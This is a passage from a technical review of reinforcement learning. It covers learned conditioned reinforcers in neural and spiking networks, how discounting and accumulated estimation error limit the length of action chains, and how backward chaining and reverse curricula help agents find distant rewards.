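Suppose that, in the first task, the network has learned to move the target from the top left corner to the left-hand cell and from there to the centre. It assigns values of 0.95 to the left-hand cell and 0.90 to the corner. The target now starts in the top middle cell, for which the network has not yet learned a move, and by chance moves left into the corner. The corner's value is above the threshold, so the network learns this move. The target now takes three moves to reach a goal that was one move away. The detour is stable because every move along it leads to a cell with a value above the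 threshold, and the network never tries other moves there.

An actor-critic could correct this. With the same discounting, the top middle cell would have a value of about 0.86, and moving straight to the centre would produce a positive TD error of about 0.09. The agent would therefore learn to prefer the direct move, as long as it sometimes tried it.

Ward recognised that his network could settle on an inefficient route. He proposes raising the threshold, or reducing the reward, until only the best route still counts as rewarding. He considers it an advantage that the agent can avoid risky exploration until someone demands better performance. In the example above, a threshold of 0.91 would work because entering the corner would no longer count as a reward. In the maze, however, the same threshold would let the network learn only the last two of the four moves. A higher threshold lowers the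 maximum chain depth the network can learn, so whoever sets it needs a rough idea of the length of the best route.

Ward also identified a timing problem. The motor nodes and the reward node share a hidden layer and produce their outputs together, so the network chooses its next action before it can learn from the value of the new state. He proposed an actor-critic design with separate pathways, in which the value pathway would finish first and train both itself and the action pathway before the next action. This would fix the timing but would not remove detours unless the actor also learned from differences in value instead of a threshold.

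The evidence for the scheme is limited. Ward says that it can learn chains of any length, but the longest he tested had four moves. The first task has only nine cells and 16 motor patterns, so a Q-learning agent could store every combination in a table of 144 numbers. Ward didn't compare his network with such an agent on either task. He gives only one presentation count for each task and doesn't say how much it varied between runs. His one test on a physical robot, which learned to turn towards a red frisbee, used only primary reward. The experiments show that a network can produce and use its own conditioned reinforcers, but they give no reason to prefer this method to ordinary TD learning.

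### Delayed reward in a spiking network

Neurons communicate by electrical pulses called spikes, which last about a thousandth of a second, but a reward may arrive seconds after the action that earned it. *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling* (Izhikevich, 2007) proposed a way for a network to learn despite this delay. Under spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), a connection strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if it fires just after. Dopamine is a chemical messenger that carries the reward signal in this model.

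A patent with the same title, granted to Izhikevich (2012), describes the simulations in detail. Each connection has a strength *s* and an eligibility trace *c*:

$$\dot{c} = -\frac{c}{\tau_c} + \text{STDP}(\tau)\,\delta(t - t_{\text{pre/post}}), \qquad \dot{s} = c\,d$$

The dots mean "rate of change". When the two neurons fire within a short interval τ of each other, the trace jumps by an amount that depends on τ. Here δ marks the moment of firing and is not the TD error. The trace then fades with a time constant τ*c* of one second. The dopamine level *d* is the same throughout the network, but it mainly changes connections whose traces have not yet faded.

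Izhikevich simulated 1,000 neurons with 100,000 connections. He picked one connection at random and set its strength to zero. Whenever its two neurons happened to fire in the right order within 10 milliseconds, he released dopamine one to three seconds later. The other neurons kept firing during the delay. In 42 of 50 runs, the chosen connection reached its maximum strength within a simulated hour, after about 40 rewards. This works because each neuron fires only about once a second, so two given neurons rarely fire close enough together by chance to disturb the trace left by their earlier firing.

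In another experiment, the network had to respond to a stimulus with more spikes in one group of neurons than in another. In fewer than 100 trials, it learned to give the rewarded response nearly 80% of the time. When Izhikevich began rewarding the other response, the network switched in fewer than 50 trials. It learned the task in all 20 runs, each with different groups of neurons. These two experiments needed no conditioned reinforcer, because the trace lasted until the reward came.

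A further simulation did produce a learned reward signal. Izhikevich strongly connected a group of neurons representing a reward to the neurons controlling dopamine. He activated a cue about one second before the reward. The cue caused a few reward neurons to fire by chance, and these made some of the dopamine-controlling neurons fire within milliseconds. The dopamine released by the actual reward then strengthened the direct connections from the cue to those dopamine-controlling neurons. After a few trials, the cue began to trigger dopamine by itself, while the response to the reward weakened. When Izhikevich added a second cue before the first, most of the response moved to the new cue.

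This resembles the way TD errors move backwards along a chain, but Izhikevich pointed out that the signal is not a true TD error. If the reward doesn't arrive, dopamine doesn't fall below its normal level, because the network has no clock to indicate when the reward was due. The trained network also responds weakly to an unexpected reward, whereas animals respond strongly.

### A simulated robot and its food containers

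In *Reinforcement Learning in a Neurally Controlled Robot Using Dopamine Modulated STDP*, Evans (2015) used Izhikevich's rule to teach a simulated robot two behaviours in sequence. The two-wheeled robot moved around an area with food inside round containers. It could detect containers from a distance, but food only from inside a container. To eat regularly, it had to learn to turn towards containers and then, once inside one, towards food.

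The robot's network had 240 neurons. Touching food always triggered a burst of dopamine through strong, fixed connections. Entering a container activated a different sensor, whose connections to the dopamine neurons started at zero and could change. The robot took about 0.8 seconds on average to reach the food after entering, and eligibility traces lasted about a second. If a dopamine neuron fired just after the robot entered, the resulting eligibility trace was still present when the robot reached the food, and the dopamine burst strengthened the connection. Entering a container was then more likely to trigger dopamine the next time.

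To test whether the robot learned this response selectively, Evans gave it equal numbers of full and empty containers, with a separate entry sensor for each kind. In all 50 trials, the connections from the full-container sensor to the dopamine neurons became more than four times as strong as those from the empty-container sensor.

This selectivity depended partly on a safeguard that let dopamine rise only if more than five dopamine neurons fired within the same millisecond. When Evans removed this requirement, the full containers had the stronger connections in only 80% of trials. A single chance spike could then release dopamine and strengthen the connection that had just been active, making another accidental release more likely. An empty container could therefore become rewarding without ever predicting food. Minsky had warned about this kind of feedback in 1961. Evans also limited the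 average strength of the connections to the dopamine neurons, which helped those from full containers become stronger than the rest.

Evans then tested whether the learned signal helped the robot learn to approach containers. Every robot in this test already turned towards food when inside one. The table gives results from 50 trials of 2,000 simulated seconds for each type of robot. Evans counted a robot as having learned to approach containers if its connections for approach were strong enough and clearly stronger than those for avoidance.

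| Type of robot | Food items collected, on average | Trials in which it learned container approach |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 224 | 0% |
| Containers never trigger dopamine | 349 | 50% |
| Robot learns a dopamine response to containers | 447 | 96% |
| Containers trigger dopamine from the start | 530 | 94% |
| Connections for approach set by hand | 808 | 100% |

The difference between 50% and 96% is good evidence that the conditioned reinforcer helped, since the robots differed only in whether containers could come to trigger dopamine. Without the reinforcer, the eligibility trace was still enough to reach 50% when food was less than a second away. The learned signal should matter more with a longer delay, but Evans didn't test one. The hand-set robot collected far more food partly because the learning robots also kept some connections for avoidance, which helped them adapt if the environment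 changed.

In a final test, a robot had to learn both behaviours from scratch. It succeeded in 82% of 50 trials, each lasting 5,000 simulated seconds. It first learned to approach food. The dopamine response to containers and the tendency to approach them then developed together. Chaining predicts this order, with learning starting closest to the primary reward. Evans suggested that the process could extend to longer chains, for example if the robot first had to find a key, but he tested only two behaviours.

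When Evans replaced the food with poison, which lowered dopamine, the robot stopped approaching it almost at once. He also kept the normal dopamine level slightly negative, which he compared to hunger. Like a penalty for every step, this weakened behaviour that brought no reward, so the robot could escape when it got stuck circling food that it couldn't turn sharply enough to reach. It escaped in all 20 trials, after 5.1 seconds on average, but in none of 20 when the normal level was slightly positive.

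The learned dopamine response itself was much harder to remove. Evans explained that if the food disappeared from the containers, entering one would still trigger dopamine, and the robot would keep approaching them. This happens mainly because the network doesn't compare expected and received reward, so an empty container produces no negative signal. The dopamine burst on entering also arrives before the trace from the container sensor has faded, so it can strengthen the connection that caused it. The effect is similar to a loop with γ = 1, in which a learned value sustains itself. Ward's network, by contrast, lost its learned rewards when the primary reward stopped.

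### What replaced these schemes

These models are now mainly of historical interest. Ward's was already outside the mainstream when he published it, since the pole-balancing actor-critic dates from 1983 and Ward cites 2013 work in which a deep network learned to play Atari games. Modern reinforcement learning agents also use networks to estimate value, but usually train them towards TD targets or observed returns. Without a threshold that treats every sufficiently good state alike, an agent can compare a short route with a long one. Researchers have since reported value signals inside language models.

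The dopamine models lacked a signal for expected rewards that fail to arrive. Evans recommended a 2011 spiking network by Chorley and Seth, which uses a sequence of firing patterns as a short-term memory of how long ago a cue appeared. This lets the network inhibit its dopamine neurons when the reward is due. If the reward comes, it cancels the inhibition. Otherwise, dopamine activity briefly drops. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes how researchers have since extended the TD account of dopamine with evidence from many neural recordings.

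The idea that a brain has to construct its own reward signal still appears in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), which argues that all rewards are ultimately internal and that even food provides more than one kind. The body senses calories and fat directly, which gives a primary reward. The pleasure of food in the mouth may be a secondary reinforcer, which the brain could build from taste and smell by TD learning.

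## How discounting and estimation error limit the length of a chain

A reward *n* steps in the future is worth γⁿ times as much as the same reward now. In Ward's network, for example, the goal is worth 1, and a fully trained reward node outputs γⁿ for a cell *n* moves from the goal. The table shows how quickly this value falls for three discount factors.

| γ | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away | Effective horizon |
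|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.006 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.00004 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 1,000 |

In the dog's returns, the exponents were one lower because the return formula doesn't discount the reward from the next action. The difference hardly matters in a long chain.

The effective horizon in the last column is 1/(1−γ), the sum of the weights 1 + γ + γ² and so on. With γ = 0.99, an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever has a return of 100, the same as if it counted the next 100 rewards in full and ignored the rest. Discounting is gradual, so a reward one effective horizon away still keeps about 37% of its value, and one three times as far away keeps about 5%. The effective horizon therefore measures how fast value fades, and how far a chain can reach also depends on how small a value the agent can still use.

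### The longest chain a threshold allows

Ward's network can use a learned value only if it exceeds the threshold θ. A cell *n* moves from the goal can therefore reward the move that leads into it only while

$$\gamma^n > \theta, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n < \frac{\ln\theta}{\ln\gamma}$$

With γ = 0.95 and θ = 0.8, the limit is 4.35, so cells up to four moves from the goal can act as rewards. The longest chain has five actions because the network can still learn the move from the fifth cell into the fourth. If the reward node used the motor nodes' threshold of 0.5 instead, thirteen cells could act as rewards and the longest chain would have fourteen actions.

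| γ | Longest chain with θ = 0.8 | Longest chain with θ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 5 actions | 14 actions |
| 0.99 | 23 actions | 69 actions |
| 0.999 | 224 actions | 693 actions |

The limit is abrupt. With γ = 0.95 and θ = 0.8, the fifth cell gets a value of 0.77, only slightly below the threshold. But entering it counts as no reward, so the network never learns to move into it.

Ward is right that the scheme allows chains of any length, depending on the reward and the discount, because a γ close enough to 1 can support any chosen depth. But once γ and θ are fixed, so is the maximum depth. His four-move maze stayed within this limit. Adding barriers to the same grid to force the target through all nine cells would have made the route eight moves long and could have tested the limit.

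Raising γ lengthens the chain much only if the reward node is accurate. If the node always settles at 98% of its training value, each step multiplies the value by 0.98γ instead of γ. With γ = 0.95 and θ = 0.8, this shortens the longest chain from five actions to four, which is just enough for the maze. With γ = 0.998, the same error shortens the longest chain far more, from 112 actions to 11.

### A cost for every step

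A cost for each step can also limit the length of a chain, even without discounting. If the reward is *b* and each step costs *c*, a state *n* steps from the reward is worth *b* − *cn*, which is positive only while *n* is less than *b*/*c*. With the values that Enquist and colleagues used in their self-control task, a reward of 5 and a cost of 0.2, the agent could take about 25 steps before the effort outweighed the reward. Ward says in his introduction that the number of actions an agent can learn depends on the size of the reward relative to the cost or pain of getting it, but his experiments include no such cost.

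A larger reward extends the chain far more under a per-step cost than under a discount. Doubling the reward doubles the maximum length under a cost, *b*/*c*. Under a discount of γ = 0.95 with a fixed threshold, doubling the reward adds only about 14 steps, however long the chain already is, because 14 steps of discounting roughly halve the reward's value.

Per-step penalties limit the length of a chain only if the agent can avoid them by stopping. A dog that can lie down without penalty should give up on a biscuit that takes too much effort to reach. But if lying down is as bad as walking, for instance because the dog gets colder either way, heading for the biscuit is still the best choice at any distance. Distant states have negative values, but the alternatives have even lower ones.

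### The shrinking gap between actions

An agent with no threshold, such as an actor-critic or a Q-learning agent, only needs the right action to have a higher value than the wrong ones. In principle this works at any distance, because even with a discount factor of 0.95, 0.95¹⁰⁰⁰ is still greater than zero. But the agent has to estimate these values, and the difference between them shrinks as the values do. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, by Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026), describes how, for agents rewarded only on reaching a goal, the advantage of any single action falls exponentially with the distance to the goal.

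How large the difference is depends on the mistake. If the wrong action ends the trial, the agent loses the full γⁿ. More often a mistake only wastes time. Suppose the dog barks once and then does everything right. It still gets the biscuit, one step later, so the difference between the right action and barking is

$$\gamma^n - \gamma^{n+1} = \gamma^n(1-\gamma)$$

| γ | 10 steps away | 100 steps away | 1,000 steps away |
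|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.030 | 0.0003 | 3 × 10⁻²⁴ |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.0037 | 0.0000004 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 0.0004 |

Suppose the agent's estimates are typically wrong by 0.01. With γ = 0.95, it can reliably recognise a wasted step only within about 31 steps of the goal, and an action that ends the trial only within about 90. Beyond those distances, random error determines which action looks better. The agent may still reach the goal, but its early actions become hesitant and wasteful while its late ones remain efficient. Pigeons trained on long chains also respond weakly in the early links.

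A higher γ preserves the difference at long distances but reduces it close to the goal. At a distance of *n* steps, the difference is largest when γ = *n*/(*n* + 1), which makes the effective horizon almost equal to the distance. No single γ is therefore best for every part of a long chain. Even with the best γ for each distance, the difference is only about 0.4% of the reward at 100 steps from the goal and 0.04% at 1,000 steps.

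### Why γ is not simply set to 1

Setting γ to 1, as language-model training often does, would remove the fading altogether. But by the formula above, a wasted step would then not reduce the value at all. Without a penalty for each step, the dog would have no reason to go to the cupboard now instead of later. In a task that never ends, the return could also be infinite, and incorrect value estimates could persist in loops that contain no reward.

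The choice of γ can change which action is best, even when every value is exact. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) gives two small examples. In the first, the agent can take a reward of 10 now or follow a longer branch to a reward of 200. It prefers the larger reward only if γ is above about 0.47. In the second, the agent can take 10 now or follow a branch with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's total is 0, so an undiscounted agent takes the 10. An agent with a γ between about 0.28 and 0.72 chooses the branch, because the loss comes one step after the gain and is discounted more. If γ is lower still, the agent takes the 10 again, because the gain of 50 is discounted too heavily.

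Samiei and colleagues then tested ten discount factors, with effective horizons from 2 steps to infinity, in grid worlds where the agent kept a separate value for every state and action. The best γ depended on the task. For collecting 40 rewards, the best effective horizon was about 16 steps when the rewards were in two tight clusters and about 32 when they were more spread out. Horizons from 32 to 512 steps worked well for reaching a single goal among patches of lava, and 128 worked best in a task that combined a large, short-lived reward with small ones. A γ of 1 was not among the best choices in any of the three tasks. The agent used no neural network, so network approximation error can't explain the result. The tests were small, however, with five to ten runs per setting on grids that an agent could cross in a few dozen moves.

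Long horizons also make returns noisier. Suppose the reward at each step varies randomly and independently, with variance σ². The discounted return then has variance σ²/(1−γ²), which is about 50σ² for γ = 0.99 and 1,000σ² for γ = 0.9995. The agent has to detect the effect of one action amid the random variation in all later rewards, and that variation grows with the horizon even if the action's effect doesn't.

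This may explain a result from NetHack, a dungeon game that people typically need tens of thousands of turns to win. In *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with PPO, a widely used actor-critic method, for 8 billion steps at a range of discount factors. Returns kept rising as γ increased to 0.9995, an effective horizon of 2,000 steps, and then collapsed at higher values. Matthews and colleagues think higher variance in the return estimates is the likely cause, but they did not test this separately. The agent was rewarded every time it revealed a new part of the map, so the experiment measures how far ahead an agent can usefully look, not whether it can learn a chain of 2,000 actions from one reward at the end.

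Matthews and colleagues also trained a two-level agent, in which a controller chooses what mixture of five rewards the lower level should pursue for the next 1 to 128 steps. The controller's γ made little difference, and even with a value close to 0.99, the two-level agent did better than the PPO agent with 0.9995. A higher γ should have helped the controller if the agent succeeded by planning further ahead, which is often the aim of such designs. Adding more kinds of reward to the mixture did help, and Matthews and colleagues conclude that the advantage probably came from better exploration.

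An older argument for a low γ treats it as regularisation, a restriction that keeps a learner from fitting chance patterns in limited data. Zhou and colleagues trace this argument to Jiang and colleagues (2015), who linked the effective horizon to the complexity of the policies an agent can choose between, and to Amit and colleagues (2020), who studied the discount factor as a regulariser. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward matters, so few policies can look best. As γ rises, more combinations of small errors can make a bad policy look good. An agent with little data may therefore do better with a lower γ than the one that defines its task. Zhou and colleagues note that lowering γ fails when the task is long and the reward comes only at the end. Even with γ = 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away is discounted to about 0.00004 of its original value, and the agent has no other reward to learn from.

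### Errors that add up without discounting

Estimation errors also limit the length of a chain, because bootstrapping passes them from each state to the one before it. If each state's estimate is slightly too high compared with the estimate of the next state, the excess grows with every step back from the goal. Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied this separately from discounting in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* by building a task with γ = 1.

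The task is a combination lock with *H* states in a fixed order. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. The agent receives a reward of −1 at each step until it reaches the last state. It has to memorise the right action for every state. Park and colleagues varied *H* from 256 to 4,096. The agent learned from recorded transitions that covered the states evenly, so it did not have to find the goal by itself.

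They compared two versions of DQN, a form of Q-learning that stores its values in a neural network. The one-step version uses the ordinary Q-learning target. The 64-step version adds up the next 64 rewards and then uses the highest value in the state it has reached:

$$\text{target} = r_{t+1} + r_{t+2} + \cdots + r_{t+64} + \max_{a} Q(S_{t+64}, a)$$

With 4,096 states, information about the goal has to pass through about 4,096 estimates in the one-step version but only 64 in the other.

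As the lock grew longer, the one-step version's success rate fell faster. To find out why, Park and colleagues measured both the TD error and the Q error, which is the difference between the estimated value and the true value. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version had much larger Q errors, and these grew with distance from the goal. A larger network, a lower learning rate and slower-changing targets helped little or not at all.

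A small TD error can occur alongside a large Q error because TD error measures only how closely each estimate matches a target based on the next estimate. If every estimate is 0.01 higher than its target, the first state's value is about 41 too high after 4,096 one-step links, compared with 0.64 after 64 longer links. Errors in random directions would partly cancel, but Q-learning takes the highest of several noisy estimates and so tends to overestimate. Park and colleagues used double Q-learning, a standard correction for this, but the errors still built up.

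The network's value estimates also need to be most accurate in the first states of the lock, where its errors are largest. A wrong action near the end loses almost all of the agent's progress, but a wrong action in the first state wastes only one step. In a lock with 4,096 states, the right action in the first state is worth about −4,095 and the wrong one about −4,096, so the network must get this small difference right to choose correctly.

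However, accumulated error may not explain the whole difference in success rates. The recordings for the 64-step version contained either 64 right actions in a row or 64 wrong ones, so its target for a wrong action included the penalties for 63 further mistakes. This widened the difference between right and wrong actions in the first state from 1 to 64, which alone would make the right action easier to pick out. The one-step version's Q errors grew with distance, which is better evidence that errors accumulate.

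Discounting limits how much error accumulates along a chain. If every update is wrong by ε in the same direction, the total error after *n* links is *n*ε when γ = 1, but it stays below ε/(1−γ) when γ is less than 1. With γ = 0.99, that limit is 100ε. Lowering γ reduces the accumulated error in the values of distant states, but it also shrinks the differences in value that the agent needs to detect there.

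### Longer updates and two-level policies

The lock is artificial, so Park and colleagues also studied four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to rearrange eight cubes. In two others, it had to solve a puzzle with 20 or 24 buttons, where pressing a button also switches its neighbours. In the fourth, a humanoid robot had to walk through a large maze. The agents learned from recordings of random but competent behaviour, such as placing cubes in random positions. The recordings contained up to one billion transitions, about a thousand times as many as usual in this field.

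More data did not solve the problem. None of four standard methods could solve all four tasks, and all of them scored zero on the eight cubes even with a billion transitions. Making the network about 35 times larger, at 591 million parameters, didn't solve it either. The same methods generally improved with more data on easier versions with two cubes or 16 buttons, which suggests that the recordings were good enough and that length was the obstacle. However, eight cubes can also be arranged in far more ways than two, so the tasks differed in more than length.

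Park and colleagues then shortened the problem in two ways. They used multi-step returns, which covered 25 steps in the puzzles and 50 in the other tasks. They also used a two-level policy, in which the upper level chooses a subgoal the same number of steps ahead and the lower level chooses actions to reach it. Their own method, double SHARSA, combines the two. The table gives average success rates after training on one billion transitions for the cubes and puzzles and 100 million for the maze.

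| Task | One-step updates, single policy | Multi-step updates, single policy | Two-level policy, imitation only | Double SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight cubes | 0% | 0% | 27% | 16% |
| 20-button puzzle | 16% | 71% | 5% | 98% |
| 24-button puzzle | 16% | 36% | 4% | 72% |
| Humanoid maze | 36% | 91% | 27% | 68% |

The first two columns show the same actor-critic method with different updates. Multi-step updates helped greatly in the puzzles and the maze but not with the cubes. The two-level method in the third column copies recorded behaviour. A single policy trained by imitation scored zero on the cubes, so adding the second level accounts for the whole rise to 27%. Accumulated value error can't be the only obstacle in long tasks, because neither imitation method estimates values. Park and colleagues suggest that the correct action for a distant goal is also a more complicated function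 of the state, which is hard for a single policy to learn.

These experiments used γ = 0.999 on recordings 1,000 to 4,000 steps long, so discounting may also have contributed. Park and colleagues trained several of their methods with a loss function that is more sensitive to small differences between low values. It generally worked better than the usual squared error, as one would expect if shrinking gaps between the values of actions were part of the difficulty.

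Neither remedy removes the limit. Updating over 50 steps divides the number of links by 50, but the number still grows in proportion to the length of the task. Park and colleagues say that their two-level methods only reduce the accumulation of error, and they leave open how to extend them simply to more levels. Multi-step returns also assume that the recorded behaviour was nearly optimal over each short stretch. If the data show a dog pulling the rope correctly and then wandering for 49 steps, a 50-step return would undervalue the pull. More data sometimes made results worse. Double SHARSA's success rate on the eight cubes fell from 22% to 16% when the data increased from 100 million to one billion transitions.

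### Distant goals and the next action

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues described another obstacle for agents that take their goal as an input. Such an agent can learn from any recording by hindsight relabelling, in which the training program picks a state that the recorded agent reached later and treats it as if it had been the goal. If a robot moved a cube to the left and ended up with three cubes in a row, its first movement becomes an example of how to get three cubes in a row.

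The further ahead the chosen state lies, the less it reveals about the first action. Three cubes can go into their final places in six different orders. If all orders are equally common, a picture of the final arrangement gives no information about which cube the robot moved first. A picture taken just after the first cube was in place would show which one it was. Zhou and colleagues measure this with conditional mutual information, written I(A; G | S), which is how much knowing the goal G reduces uncertainty about the action A when the state S is already known. It is zero for the final arrangement of the cubes and about 1.6 bits for the arrangement after the first move. They prove that a more distant future state never carries more information than a nearer one if the recorded agent chose its actions from its current state alone. The information strictly decreases when different paths lead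 to the same state.

They also derive a bound on how much a policy can depend on its goal:

$$E\left[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi^*, \beta)^2\right] \le \frac{E\left[\Delta_Q^2\right]}{8\alpha^2} + I(A; G \mid S)$$

Here β is the average recorded behaviour in a state, whatever the goal, and π\* is the policy that training aims for. The distance D between them is 0 if they choose every action with the same probability. Δ_Q is the difference between the highest and lowest action values, and α controls how closely the policy follows the recordings. Both terms on the right shrink as goals become more distant. When both are close to zero, the policy does roughly what the recorded agent usually did, regardless of the goal. A policy trained by imitation has only the information term, so distant goals should be a bigger problem for it than for a policy that also learns values.

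To test this, Zhou and colleagues gave trained policies ideal subgoals a short, fixed distance ahead. The test was equally hard for every policy, and only the distance of the training goals varied. Training on more distant goals made imitation policies much worse at reaching the nearby subgoals, while policies trained with reinforcement learning declined less. In both cases, the networks' actions depended less on the goal and more on the current state, even when the goal was close. Policies could still do well when most of their training goals were near and only some were distant. Using unrelated states as training goals harmed every method.

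Their remedy first trains a separate policy on nearby goals only. The main policy then learns to match both that policy's actions and how those actions change when the state changes slightly. On a task with three cubes, this method succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 4% for a similar method that matches only the actions. With four cubes, the rates were only 3% and 0%.

The informational problem arises when one policy has to serve many goals. A dog that only wants biscuits doesn't have this problem, because its goal never varies and it has no goal input to ignore. A chain partly avoids the problem because the state that rewards each action is only one step ahead, so it gives as much information about that action as any later state could. But something still has to choose the right nearby states, and in this experiment an ideal planner did so.

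## Finding the first reward and building the chain from its end

Before the dog gets its first biscuit from the cupboard, every learned value in the kitchen is zero. The open cupboard can't reward pulling the rope, because it has never been followed by food. A chaining agent, like every other TD learner, can only pass value back from a state that already has some. It therefore has to reach a primary reward at least once by some other means, usually by chance.

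### The cost of finding a reward by chance

Enquist and colleagues calculated how long this would take in a simple task. An animal has to perform *l* actions in the right order. At each step it picks one of *m* behaviours, only one of which is correct, and any mistake sends it back to the start. If it picks at random, it gets the whole sequence right about once in *m*ˡ attempts. With four actions and ten behaviours, that is about once in 10,000 attempts.

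Most of the learning time goes into that first success. Suppose a single reward is enough to teach an action. After the first reward, which takes about 10,000 attempts, the animal knows the fourth action, and the state preceding that action has gained value. Reaching that state takes three correct choices, so the animal learns the third action after about 1,000 more attempts. The second action takes about 100 attempts and the first about 10. The total is about 11,110 attempts, 90% of them before the first reward. An eligibility trace, which credits the earlier actions immediately, could save only the other 10%.

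Easier food nearby makes a long sequence harder to learn. A young predator that can catch small prey with one action and large prey with several will get most of its early rewards from small prey. It will then hunt small prey more often and get less practice with large prey.

Inborn tendencies can help by reducing *m*, the number of behaviours an animal tries. Squirrels aren't born able to open nuts, but a squirrel holding one mostly rotates it, bites it or pries at it. Halving *m* cuts the number of possible four-action sequences to a sixteenth.

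### Starting closer to the reward

A squirrel sometimes finds a hazelnut that is already cracked, and can then learn to pry it open before it has learned to crack one. Enquist and colleagues use "entry pattern" for the rule that determines where attempts begin, and they show that this rule can matter more than anything else in the task. In their formulas, *a* is the number of trials the animal needs to learn a rewarded action. The table gives the number of attempts for ten behaviours and *a* = 1.

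| Where attempts start | Formula | 3 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the beginning | *amˡ* | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |
| At a random step | *aml*(*l* + 1)/2 | 60 | 100 | 360 |
| At the last step not yet learned | *aml* | 30 | 40 | 80 |

The figure of 100 for random starts is the sum of the attempts needed to learn each of the four actions. One attempt in four starts at the last step, where the animal picks the correct behaviour one time in ten, so it learns the last action after about 40 attempts. If we then count only attempts that start at steps it hasn't yet learned, the third action takes about 30, the second 20 and the first 10.

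If only one attempt in ten starts at a random step and the rest start at the beginning, the animal finds its first reward in fewer than 400 attempts on average, instead of 10,000.

How quickly an animal learns a sequence also depends on what happens after a mistake. A predator that makes a mistake usually loses its prey, but a squirrel whose first bite fails still has the nut. If a mistake leaves the animal where it was, it can learn the sequence in about *ml*(*l* + 1)/2 single choices, even if it always starts at the beginning. This applies to the dog in the kitchen, because barking at the closed cupboard wastes time but doesn't send it back to the hall. With ten behaviours to choose from, it would get its first biscuit after about 30 choices and know the whole route after about 60.

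Other animals can also bring a learner closer to a reward. Lind and colleagues describe small birds that approached milk bottles because other birds were there, then learned by themselves to pierce the foil cap and skim off the cream.

The case for associative learning in nature depends heavily on help of this kind. In a later book, Enquist, Ghirlanda and Lind claim that associative learning very likely explains every sequence that animals learn. A review published by the British Society for the Philosophy of Science calls this claim bold and points out that their version of associative learning usually adds inborn biases and often a friendly environment. The formula *amˡ* still applies to a long sequence with no such help.

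### Backward and forward chaining

Animal trainers can arrange a favourable start by backward chaining, which means teaching the last action first. A trainer would put the dog in front of the open cupboard until it reliably took the biscuit, then in front of the closed cupboard until it pulled the rope, and finally in the hall. The dog learns only one new action at a time, and that action leads to a state that already has value. Teachers use the same procedure with people. A teacher showing a child how to wash their hands at first does everything except turn off the tap, and leaves that to the child.

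In forward chaining, the dog always starts in the hall, but the trainer changes what earns a biscuit. At first the dog gets one for walking to the cupboard, and later it must also pull the rope. Backward chaining changes only the starting state. According to Enquist and colleagues, the learning time for both methods grows in proportion to the length of the sequence.

This formula leaves out a drawback of forward chaining. Once the trainer stops rewarding the walk to the cupboard on its own, the dog gets no reward until it discovers the rope. With ten behaviours to try, that takes about ten attempts, and the value of walking to the cupboard fades in the meantime. If the trainer raises the requirement too soon, the dog could stop walking to the cupboard before it discovers the rope.

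Enquist and colleagues compared their prediction with published data from macaques and pigeons that had learned by forward chaining to press keys in a fixed order. The number of attempts rose roughly linearly with sequence length, as the model predicts. In one of the two pigeon studies, only five of the seven birds learned the four-step sequence. The other two have no learning time to include, so the figure for four steps probably comes from the better learners and may be too low. The studies also set different standards for success, from 70% to 80% correct.

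These data are good evidence against exponential growth under this kind of training, but weaker evidence for conditioned reinforcement. Any learner that adds one action at a time would produce a similar line, including one that relies on eligibility traces.

People can also learn a sequence backward without a trainer who changes the starting point. In *Multiple associative structures created by reinforcement and incidental statistical learning mechanisms*, people learned which sequence of four stimuli, such as pictures, led to a reward. The stimuli were labelled A to D. After each block of learning, people entered the sequence they believed was correct. They included C and D first, then B, on average from the second block, and finally A. Some began with a longer sequence and gradually removed the wrong items from its beginning. Chaining predicts this backward order, but the test measured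 what people could report, and they may have been reasoning back from the reward.

### Reverse curricula

Machine-learning researchers use backward chaining under the name "reverse curriculum". Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, began with a task almost identical to the one Enquist and colleagues analysed. An agent walks along a cliff with *N* states. In each state, one action takes it forward and the other makes it fall, and it gets a reward only at the end. When the agent always started at the beginning, the number of steps it needed to learn the task grew exponentially with *N*. When Salimans and Chen instead started it one step from the end and moved the start back each time it had learned the next action, the number of steps grew only with the square of *N*. This agrees with the linear formula above, because that formula counts attempts,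 and each attempt takes more steps as the start moves back.

They then applied the method to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. To reach the first key, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps.

Salimans and Chen recorded a single demonstration with a tool that let them rewind the game and correct mistakes. It scored 71,500 points in about 15 minutes. Training started near the end of the recording, with 1,024 copies of the agent playing in parallel. Whenever at least 20% of them matched the demonstration's score for the rest of the game, the program moved the starting point earlier. After about 50 billion frames, the agent could play from the beginning and scored 74,500. The best earlier result that Salimans and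 Chen list was 41,098. The agent received no reward for copying the demonstration, and it beat the recorded score by collecting extra diamonds. It also used a key that reappears after some time, which Salimans and Chen had not known about.

However, the resulting chain was fragile. When the game repeated the agent's previous action a quarter of the time, its average score fell to 10,000. The method also worked much worse on two other Atari games, Gravitar and Pitfall. Training took two weeks on 128 graphics processors, so Salimans and Chen could not measure how much the result varied between runs.

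A reverse curriculum doesn't need a demonstration. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Florensa, Held and colleagues gave their program only one example of a completed task, such as a key turned in its lock. The program placed a simulated robot arm in that state, moved it at random for 50 steps, and used the positions it reached as new starting points. It then kept those from which the arm succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time and made more random movements from there. It also mixed in some earlier starting points so that the policy would keep working from those too.

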